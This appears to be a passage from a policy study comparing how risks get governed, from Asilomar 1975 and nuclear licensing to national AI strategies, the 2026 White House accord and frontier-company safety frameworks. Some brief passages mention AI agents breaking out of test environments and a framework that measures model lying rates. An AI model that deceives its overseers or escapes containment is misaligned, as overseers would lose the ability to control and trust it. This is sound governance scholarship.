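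The NRC had also assessed the effects of a possible accident at TMI-1, which had not happened either. Rehnquist treated this as an entirely different case because it concerned what would follow if the risk came true. The commission therefore studied a disaster that would probably never happen, but could ignore the distress that residents said the restart would cause even if nothing went wrong.

Rehnquist also had practical reasons. Agencies would have needed psychiatric expertise that had no other use in their work, and he doubted that they could distinguish illness caused by fear from illness caused by dislike of a government decision. He compared the case to earlier lawsuits in which neighbours had objected to a jail and to low-income housing because they expected crime. If fear had counted, opponents could have used an environmental law to delay such housing by reporting that the plans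 made them anxious. Dougherty (1983) argued in the *Environmental Law Reporter* that Congress had given health the highest priority in the Act, but he could not seriously fault the result. He complained that the opinion left too many loose ends to clarify the law.

Fear therefore met only the first of the four conditions. The NRC named it in its notice but neither assessed it nor tied it to any action. Jasanoff describes the ruling as a way of containing "nuclear fear". Under Rehnquist's ruling, residents could still take their objections to the political process, and Congress could still give agencies a more explicit instruction. TMI-1 returned to service in 1985.

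### What the scientists at Asilomar chose to govern

In genetic engineering, the researchers themselves raised the alarm. *Recombinant DNA* is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned in 1971 to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned him to object that the hybrid might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed that part of the work. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to put off certain experiments, including those that would join DNA from animal viruses to other self-copying DNA.

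About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. Berg made the final choice of whom to invite. About 90 of the scientists were American and 60 came from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, told participants that if they failed to reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

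The participants pictured a future of rapid discovery with one great danger in it, an engineered microbe that escaped from a laboratory and caused disease. Their answer was containment. Physical containment meant protective rooms and equipment, and biological containment meant using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The more hazardous an experiment seemed, the stricter its containment had to be. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015), in Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, count four physical levels and three biological ones. (AI companies' thresholds, with stronger safeguards at each step, are also a form of containment.)

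On the last morning, only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement, among them James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. The next day, a new advisory committee on the subject at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in 1976. Within two years of Berg's letter, the escape of an engineered organism had a name, a hazard scale, a responsible committee and required precautions.

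Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha list what the Asilomar meeting left out. The agenda explicitly excluded ethics and biosecurity (the deliberate misuse of organisms). Participants didn't consider the intentional release of engineered organisms, because they felt they could not reliably assess or manage its risks. They gave little time to ecology and none to patents, farmers, food security or the change from laboratory to industrial scale. According to Inf'OGM (2025), one participant, the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, complained in 1975 that nobody there had explicitly considered the broader social and ethical implications, including the possible engineering of human beings.

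Fredrickson directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for its guidelines, so he had a stake in Asilomar's reputation, but his account contains much evidence for its critics. Science for the People, a campaigning group whose signatories included molecular biologists, sent an open letter asking for public participation. Attendees received copies but never formally discussed it. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the members of one panel whether they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted having too little experience. On the third evening, lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the US secretary of labor might have the final say over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and prove that they could finish the job. Fear of outside regulation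 thus helped produce an agreement and gave participants a reason to limit it to matters they could settle among themselves.

### From the laboratory to the field

Containment suited organisms that were supposed to stay indoors. A genetically modified (GM) crop is useful only once a farmer plants it outside.

In 1986 the Reagan administration adopted the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, under which existing agencies would apply existing laws. They would regulate the products of genetic engineering rather than the process, on the view that a product's properties matter more than how it was made. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha see Asilomar's picture of risk in this policy, because research stayed almost free of oversight beyond laboratory containment and regulators looked only at the final products. But they don't show that officials took the idea from Asilomar, and an administration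 that favoured deregulation had its own reasons for the policy. The arrangement also caused friction inside the government, and by 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency, one of five agencies on the committee that coordinated biotechnology policy, had announced that it would stop attending until the committee was reformed.

American regulators then approved GM crops with little public notice. Activists had to sue to make regulators follow existing law, such as the requirement for an environmental impact statement under the same Act that PANE had used. Abroad, opponents destroyed test plots and boycotted products, governments restricted American imports, and the dispute reached the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha interpret the whole conflict as citizens reopening the questions that Asilomar had excluded.

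The silence about release at Asilomar in 1975 can't be the whole explanation for the later opposition to GM crops. In 1990, the European Community passed separate laws on the contained use of GM organisms and on their deliberate release into the environment. This made release governable before most GM crops reached the market, yet opposition was still fiercer in Europe than in the United States. A critic of Asilomar could answer that the European laws covered hazards to health and the environment but left out who would own the seeds and what kind of farming people wanted. That answer fits the protests well, since one of their main targets was the seed company Monsanto. But it also implies that a broader assessment of physical risks, the easiest thing to add to a set of rules, would not have prevented the opposition.

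### Whether Asilomar worked

In a 2008 article that Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha quote, Berg credited the meeting with allowing geneticists to "push research to its limits without endangering public health." According to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), he attributed this success to the meeting's focus on plausible risks that technical experts could feasibly address.

No epidemic followed, but if the danger was small to begin with, the lack of accidents is weak evidence that the rules prevented any. At a conference in Falmouth in 1977, scientists rejected the idea that there was a serious risk of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* turning into a dangerous pathogen, and the NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978. The rules also made some research harder. The working group on animal and plant genes had put "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers expose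 bacteria or viruses to fragments of a whole genome, in the highest hazard class, so they had to be done in scarce high-containment laboratories.

Fredrickson writes that a fair judge may not use hindsight, because nobody knew in 1975 that the feared hazards would never appear or that the techniques would produce a great deal of valuable knowledge. The caution was reasonable by this standard. The organisers' omissions are somewhat harder to defend, because Science for the People, the lawyers and Sinsheimer had all raised some of the omitted topics by the end of that year.

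Much of the disagreement about Asilomar comes from asking different questions. Blue and Hogan cite a 2015 study that Katja Grace wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose title describes the conference as "a case study in risk mitigation". That framing raises the question of whether the participants reduced a danger. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha ask who had the right to decide, and they quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists were making public policy "in private." Asilomar could have been a sensible way to deal with laboratory accidents even if it was a bad way to settle the future of agriculture.

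Some of the original organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference came to doubt that anyone could repeat it. Many of them attended a meeting in 2000 where, according to Blue and Hogan, participants agreed that the model no longer fitted. Opinion on biotechnology had polarised, and commercial interests had made it harder to trust scientists to govern themselves. Berg still helped to organise a similar meeting in 2015 on editing human genes that children would inherit, this time with ethicists and legal experts. Despite that meeting, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited human embryos three years later.

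### A wider agenda at the fiftieth anniversary

The organisers of the anniversary meeting in February 2025 tried to correct the earlier omissions. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* describes about 300 participants from 25 countries, including social scientists, artists and members of indigenous organisations. Biological weapons, absent in 1975, were one of five themes, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Other groups discussed AI, synthetic cells and the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory. But few Africans attended, according to one who wrote about the meeting for ISAAA AfriCenter.

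The meeting produced 27 "entreaties", which Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* puts the minimum for publication at 30 named authors or endorsers, only about a tenth of those present.

Making Science Public compares the two results using the theory of *speech acts*, which studies what people do by saying something. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into a rule. In 2025 the participants petitioned others to act, so regulators had no promise to adopt. The later meeting named many more risks but moved them less far toward meeting the four conditions.

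The wide agenda may not have caused the weak commitments of 2025. The scientists of 1975 wanted to restart experiments they had paused themselves, and a funding agency was ready to act the next day. Their successors in 2025 had neither a pause to lift nor an agency waiting. The 2025 organisers had also chosen a rule that allowed an entreaty to be published even if nearly everyone present disagreed with it.

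### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, is a less useful case because its history isn't finished. The most famous danger was a swarm of self-copying machines that would consume everything around them, an idea Eric Drexler popularised in 1986. The products that reached the shops were more modest, such as sunscreen containing very fine mineral particles, and they raise ordinary questions of toxicology. Since 2013 the European Union has required cosmetics companies to label such ingredients "nano".

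In *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), edited by Jasanoff and Kim, Regula Valérie Burri compared the framing of nanotechnology governance in Germany and the United States. The technology is much the same in both countries, so differences between their rules must have other causes. Jasanoff suggests some in her general contrast between the two political systems. She lists innovation as the benefit Americans look for in technology, and social cohesion and the avoidance of risk as the benefits Germans look for. The political risks she names include over-regulation for the United States and uncontrolled risks for Germany. These generalizations about whole countries need checking against actual rules, which is harder for nanotechnology because much of the law that applies in Germany comes from the European Union.

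### Borrowing Asilomar for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, held an invitation-only conference on AI at Asilomar. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) says the purpose was to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision and what it was. The organisers had collected opinions from existing reports and condensed them into draft principles. The conference produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues. The institute's *AI Principles* counts 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others among the signatories.

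Blue and Hogan object that the institute used Asilomar's reputation to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority. They argue that the principles direct attention to superintelligent AI and away from documented harms such as discrimination and surveillance. They also criticize the guest list for leaving out prominent critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini. Finally, they object that many of the people behind the 2017 meeting had a financial interest in AI, whereas publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting.

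The argument about money is the strongest, partly because Berg made it himself. In 2008 he warned that it would be "too late" for this kind of self-government once corporate scientists dominated a field. His warning doesn't depend on any position on superintelligence.

The complaint about longtermism is less well supported. Blue and Hogan describe conference sessions on fairer laws and on how automation might leave people without an income. The principles also mention personal data and shared benefits, so the participants did name some present harms, though they sometimes treated them thinly. For example, Principle 12 protects the data that people generate but, as Blue and Hogan point out, not the data that others collect about them. Blue and Hogan also wrongly credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the concept of effective altruism, which William MacAskill, Toby Ord and others developed.

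Blue and Hogan notice that the two meetings treated risks they could not assess differently, which weakens the idea of a single "Asilomar model". The scientists of 1975 set such risks aside and concentrated on laboratory hazards that they understood, whereas the participants in 2017 gave a prominent place to dangers that nobody could assess. Critics call both meetings narrow, but a remedy for one could make the other worse. Insisting on measurable risks would have removed superintelligence from the 2017 list, but it also kept the release of GM crops off the agenda in 1975.

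The AI principles had less effect on conduct because they did not specify tests, responsible bodies or required steps, and no agency adopted them as the NIH had adopted the 1975 statement. In March 2023 the institute cited one of the principles in an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading companies did not pause. The geneticists had paused before writing their rules, while their field was small and depended mostly on public money, whereas by 2023 AI companies were already competing to sell products.

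### Testing an analogy

Writers on AI often compare it to an earlier technology, and each comparison implies a different view of which risks count. The California report on frontier AI policy also draws on earlier technologies. Four questions help to judge whether such a comparison holds. They are most useful when applied to a specific proposal, such as having leading AI developers meet and agree on safety rules as the geneticists did.

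At the time of the Asilomar conference in 1975, genetic engineering was mostly done in universities, and the NIH could attach conditions to the grants their laboratories depended on. An agreement among AI companies would have no such funder to enforce it. Nuclear power is a closer match in ownership, since private firms owned the American plants, but those firms needed a licence to operate. Anyone who cites Asilomar in favour of self-regulation should therefore explain what would replace the grant conditions.

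The Asilomar rules were meant to stop engineered organisms from escaping the laboratory. Some AI risks also involve something getting out, such as the theft of a model or an AI agent breaking out of a test environment. Others arise when a product works as its seller intended, for example when an employer uses it to reject applicants unfairly or a campaign uses it to write propaganda. Tighter laboratory security would not prevent these harms, which resemble the risks of a GM crop more than those of an escaped microbe. A single precedent is therefore unlikely to suit both kinds of risk.

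*Who was absent?* A researcher can compare the guest list with a list of the people who would be harmed if things went wrong. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant in the 1975 Asilomar meeting, thought it lacked ecologists with a global point of view. The historian Sheldon Krimsky suggested that the organisers could also have approached infectious disease specialists, environmental organisations and occupational health groups, but he admitted that they might then have lost control of the issues. A better question is whether anyone from outside the field could change the text, because attendance alone isn't enough. Lawyers attended Asilomar, and their warnings made the scientists keener to settle matters themselves.

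*Could the scope be reopened?* The NIH committee held its forty-second meeting in 1990. By then the NIH had loosened the rules as new evidence arrived and added a few representatives of the public interest, although Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha doubt that they had much influence. But the committee mostly adjusted the treatment of a risk already on its list. Adding a new kind of risk took lawsuits in the case of American GM crops and a change of political system in the case of South Korean reactors. An AI company can revise its safety framework much more easily, but it can just as easily remove a risk, as OpenAI did with persuasion in 2025. So it matters who besides the company can reopen the question of which risks the framework covers, and whether they can do so before the harm has happened.

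## Which futures national strategies describe and which risks they act on

An AI company decides for itself whether to reconsider which risks its safety framework covers, but a government can give that decision to a public body. Governments often announce such assignments in a national AI strategy, alongside a description of the future they want. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) observes that national strategies assign roles to companies and public authorities and make some risks more visible than others.

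### Reading a strategy twice

A researcher reads each national strategy twice. The first time, the researcher notes what the government expects AI to do for the country and lists every danger it mentions, even those that get only half a sentence. The second time, the researcher ignores the vision and looks for money, organisations and duties: who receives a budget, which body the government sets up or renames, and who has to report to whom and by when. Comparing the two readings shows which dangers the government mentions but gives nobody the task of handling.

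Some of the dangers described in national strategies concern having too little AI. In its 2018 AI strategy, the US Defense Department warned that failure to adopt AI would leave it with outdated systems and reduce American prosperity. Germany's high-tech strategy of the same year warned that in digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) quotes both passages. These dangers are the easiest for a government to act on because the remedy is to spend money on AI.

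### The same story in four countries

Bareis and Katzenbach read fourteen documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, published between July 2017 and June 2021 and ranging from the Chinese government's development plan to a speech by President Macron. They looked for recurring steps in the arguments and found much the same story in all four countries.

National strategies first present AI either as a break with everything before it or as the next in a line of revolutions. Both versions make AI look like a force that arrives by itself. The strategies then argue that the country has to adopt AI because other countries are moving fast, and prosperity and security depend on keeping up. Finally, they admit that nobody knows how things will turn out, and give this uncertainty as the reason the nation needs strong leaders. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this conclusion is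 hard to reconcile with the opening, since an unstoppable force would leave leaders little to decide.

The futures that national strategies describe differ a great deal. German officials wrote about manufacturing and the self-determination of citizens, and American officials about workers, industry and the removal of barriers to innovation. The sharpest contrast is between France and China. Macron warned in 2018 of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology stops being an instrument of freedom and becomes a form of control. The Chinese plan of 2017 proposed that AI should "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to help maintain social stability. The plan thus presented monitoring by AI, which Macron treated as a danger, as a public service. A list of only the dangers each government named would therefore omit it for China.

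Bareis and Katzenbach offer the least support for the lock-in effect, in which a government that has invested in a promise needs it to come true. They concentrate on how arguments are made in the documents, deliberately give less attention to funding and regulation, and take this mechanism largely from earlier studies of other technologies. They write only that path dependency "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road". Testing this would require budgets from several later years, including some from governments that had changed their minds.

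The article is now a historical record of how governments wrote about AI before ChatGPT. The theme of a race survives in the US government's July 2025 plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The largest change is that several governments now employ people to test the most capable models for severe dangers, which no country did when Macron gave his speech.

### What the replies to the draft EU law show

A strategy gives only the government's view. Bakiner's 2023 study examines 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act from people who wanted to influence it. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, he found that respondents disagreed about what AI is and how it relates to society, how far law can or should steer technology, and how much legislators should intervene in scientific debates. They also disagreed with the lawmakers about which features of AI mattered for regulation. The people who responded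 to the European Commission in 2021 therefore did not share a single vision of AI.

Those respondents were commenting on a draft without a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Legislators added one before they adopted the Act in 2024, and a Code of Practice followed in 2025. Bakiner's results therefore can't show what the same groups thought of these later rules.

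*How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) compares the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019 with the Act and the Code. It codes each document for eight items, including the desired future, the types of risk and the actors responsible for dealing with them. It concludes that the EU now treats large technology companies as partners in regulation and presents social problems as technical ones. The coding suits the double reading because it records the future and the responsible actor separately. However, the three documents serve different purposes. The Code exists to help companies comply with the Act, so companies were bound to appear in it as the ones doing the work, whatever its drafters thought about Silicon Valley.

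### Four summits

Since 2023, governments have also described the future of AI jointly at a series of international summits, each with a different host and subject.

| Summit | What the main text stressed | Who received a task |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe harm from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | New safety institutes in Britain and the United States; an international panel of scientists |
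| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | A network of safety institutes; sixteen companies that promised to publish safety frameworks |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Access, sustainability and work | Observatories on energy use and on jobs |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI, development and skills | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and resources |

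Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, criticise the Bletchley summit and the G7's parallel Hiroshima process for framing safety narrowly. They call the result a *visibility gap* between the harms that research documents and the speculative dangers that governments discuss. They support the claim about research by sorting 167 papers into 14 categories of harm. Their claim about governments has weaker support because they did not code the summit documents in the same way.

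The critics are wrong if they mean that the Bletchley summit ignored present harms, because the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration mentioned bias, privacy, fairness and transparency as well as catastrophe. But the critics are right about which risks were assigned to an institution. Severe risks got institutes with staff and access to models, while the signatories affirmed the importance of bias and privacy without creating any comparable body for them.

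The Paris summit, by contrast, produced observatories for energy use and employment but little for severe risks. The observatories can measure problems but can't order anyone to fix them. Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration, and the British government complained that it didn't deal adequately with national security. The institutes from 2023 kept testing models, so severe risks still had bodies responsible for them even though they were no longer at the top of the agenda. The New Delhi declaration included secure and trusted AI as a theme, but its signatories relied on voluntary measures.

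### The renamed institutes

Three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, shared with the Home Office, would study criminal uses including fraud and child sexual abuse images. The institute therefore took on responsibility for crime and gave up responsibility for bias, which its original 2023 plans had covered through tests for biased outputs. Britain's equality and data protection regulators kept their existing powers.

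The US government followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the new centre to focus on what it called demonstrable risks, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. It also asked the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which made the centre responsible for dangers from foreign regulators as well as from foreign models.

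Much of the work carried on after the renaming, although the new name suggests that testing for safety had ended. Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive* describes agreements on safety research, testing and evaluation that the institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic under its old name. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes a later agreement under which the renamed centre leads tests of the capabilities and security of unreleased models from three more companies.

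### The American plan and the Chinese framework

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race that America must win and gives many instructions for winning it. On the day the plan was released, President Trump also ordered officials to promote exports of complete American AI systems, an order that VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI* presents as support for the industry. The government thus had a programme from the start for addressing the danger of falling behind.

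The plan addressed other dangers more than its title suggests. It recommended that the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats. Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. The plan also proposed a research hub at the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on workers, including job losses, though the hub would not itself prevent those losses.

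By contrast, the plan recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its widely used guide to managing AI risks. Researchers usually can't tell whether a document omits a risk by oversight or on purpose, but the explicit recommendation shows that this omission was deliberate.

Chinese authorities published version 2.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It names a much broader range of dangers than the American plan, covering flaws in models, misuse in particular applications and wider effects on society. Among these dangers are loss of human control, help with weapons of mass destruction, unemployment and emotional dependence on chatbots. But the framework is technical guidance from a standards committee. It makes recommendations to developers, service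 providers and users, and gives no agency new powers over these dangers. Chinese regulators impose binding duties through separate measures. A researcher who counted only the dangers named would rate the Chinese document far above the American one, but would revise that rating after looking for new offices and budgets.

### A name and a text

The events of September 2026 make a good exercise, because the words and the commitments moved in different directions within a week.

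Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that month to hold talks on AI, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" for AI, but the Chinese statement kept the ordinary term. The two sides agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI by November and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The American name suggests talks about machines far more capable than people, but the incidents could just as well involve an existing software agent that misbehaves.

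On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order telling officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the order covers correspondence, communications and documents other than statutes, as far as the law permits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition, so the government adopted the term before defining it.

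This can mislead anyone who codes documents by keyword. A count of "superintelligence" in American official texts will jump after that date, even where officials are writing about the same chatbots as before. The new usage has already reached the press, including VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, whose *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* calls the heads of the industry "SI leaders". Searches have to include both terms, and coders should classify each passage by the technology it describes, as they would with strong and weak AI narratives.

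Also on 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to ensure that the models don't hack into systems, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which reproduces much of the wording. These are dangers of models that the companies already have, so the accord's second title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", reported in Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, fits the contents better.

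The Accord partly meets the four conditions for a governable risk. It names several risks, makes an internal team at each company responsible for checking the controls and a board committee responsible for overseeing the work, and requires that the problems they identify be fixed. It is weakest on assessment. Business Standard reports that there is no common auditor or single method of testing, though the companies plan to meet regularly to develop standards. An outside evaluator will check whether each company's controls are "operating as intended", so it could approve working controls that cover too little. The signatories also set no level of danger at which a company must stop, and nobody can enforce the promise in court, though the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

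The Accord's list doesn't mention discrimination, elections or jobs, although the word "like" leaves it open to additions. The administration is excited by superintelligence, but it has also acted on an ordinary harm. In March 2026 it obtained a promise from companies about household electricity bills. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) lists seven signatories, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, and quotes the presidential adviser David Sacks as saying that new data centres would not raise residential prices. The companies agreed to supply their own power or expand existing plants, and to pay for grid upgrades, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*. Like the Accord, the pledge isn't legally binding, and critics doubt that anyone can build the plants fast enough, but households can at least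 check their bills. Voters notice electricity prices, which probably explains the pledge better than any picture of future AI does.

Later news reports add detail about the talks with China. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also described a direct channel through which either side can warn the other about serious incidents. As described, the channel allows warnings but does not require them, and its value depends on whether both governments define a serious incident the same way. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump called AI "almost completely good", as quoted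 by VOA, and opposed any global regulation that would stifle it.

In October, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, it will consult consumer groups, religious organisations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. If the report identifies dangers outside the Accord, the next thing to check is whether an agency is assigned to handle them.

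### Military use

Many documents about AI risk leave out military uses of AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report written mainly by researchers in China with a co-lead at Cambridge, acknowledges that military AI brings a range of risks and is an important part of safety governance. It then excludes the subject, in keeping with its research focus. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the four layers of the White House Accord don't mention military use.

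There can be a good reason to exclude military AI. EU member states keep responsibility for their own national security, so a European law covering it would have raised a dispute about who has the power to pass it. Governments also discuss military AI elsewhere, for example at the summits on responsible military use that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. A researcher should therefore look for a separate military document before calling the exclusion a gap. Two of the five American texts that Bareis and Katzenbach studied came from the Defense Department.

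A defense strategy may treat AI risk very differently from a civilian report. The quoted passage from the 2018 Defense Department strategy concerns the danger of adopting AI too slowly, while the civilian reports that exclude military use concern AI that people can't control. That exclusion is based on how a model is used, but a hospital and an army can use the same model. The only public evidence about a system that helps choose targets may then come from tests that a company designed for civilian customers.

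Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This is the most recent promise in this area, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. In November 2024, the White House published a narrower agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, neither side can say which decisions the newer promise covers or how anyone would notice that a commander had broken it.

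### What agencies do afterwards

A civil servant might object that this analysis takes national strategies too seriously. Ministers write them to impress investors and voters, agencies work from statutes and budgets, and a risk that a strategy omits may have had a regulator for decades. In most rich countries, for example, an employer who uses AI to reject applicants because they are women breaks ordinary discrimination law, whether or not the national AI strategy mentions it.

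The reply is largely right, and applies to impressive strategies as much as to thin ones. Tran distinguishes an announcement, which shows that a body has a mandate, from an evaluation of what the body has done. A regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. Ethical language in a strategy shows even less, because it doesn't establish that the people affected can influence any decision.

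The World Internet Conference report suggests that countries often give institutions responsibility for AI without having stable arrangements for learning about accidents. It assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report warns against reading its results as a ranking, and public information leaves out anything governments do in secret. Its contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which have an interest in how governments judge AI risk.

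Strategies are still some evidence of which risks agencies will work on less. An agency seldom hires people for a task that its government has told it to drop, so the British statement on bias and the American instruction on misinformation are reasonable grounds for expecting less work on both. To check, a researcher would compare the agencies' published tests, job advertisements and spending before and after 2025. If a strategy mentions unemployment but assigns nobody to deal with it, the researcher can report that, but should read the labour ministry's budget before writing that the government is doing nothing.

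## How company safety frameworks decide which risks to track

A risk missing from an AI company's safety framework can easily go without a required response, because the company may have no other published document that can delay a model's release. By contrast, a government that leaves unemployment out of its AI strategy usually still has a labour ministry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

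### From a risk category to a decision

The companies use different vocabulary but work through similar steps. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, staff write a *threat model* for biological and chemical weapons, which describes who might cause severe harm with a model's help, and how. They then use it to derive *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which the risk rises meaningfully. A model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run laboratory equipment to produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

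Asking novices to build weapons would be unsafe, so evaluators use proxies. They test the model's knowledge of five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, with questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI also sets an indicative score in advance. If a model stays below it, the company's Safety Advisory Group may decide that no further action is needed. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for slower studies, including laboratory work.

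Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI staff list the ways the harm could still happen in the planned release and match each one to safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users or restricting access. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, but OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protection. It may do this only if it says so publicly, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer.

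In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) started with outcomes to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in at a company with excellent security, and worked back to the capabilities a model would need to cause them. Meta had to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and the company couldn't reduce the risk. xAI relied more on benchmark scores. In its August 2025 framework, it assessed the danger of losing control of a model partly by how often the model lied on the MASK test. It accepted any rate below 50 per cent, a rule that is easy to apply but would pass a model that lied in 45 per cent of the test cases.

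Companies do this work only for risks they have already decided to track. Meta and OpenAI have both published the criteria they used to decide.

### The inclusion criteria

Meta published its criteria in February 2025. OpenAI followed in April with a longer list, and acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly informed it.

| Criterion | Meta, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal pathway to the outcome, with at least one scenario that testers can simulate | There is a causal pathway to severe harm |
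| Measurable | No separate criterion | The company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm |
| Catastrophic (Meta) or severe (OpenAI) | Effects are large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | Thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Existing tools can't produce the outcome at that scale, for that actor or at that cost | The same, without frontier AI and with the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline |
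| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | The same |

A risk has to meet every criterion to be tracked. If a risk has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of five criteria, and the chances are independent, its chance of meeting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Real criteria overlap, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows how five reasonable requirements can produce a very short list of risks. thezvi objects that the resulting list covers only "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong."

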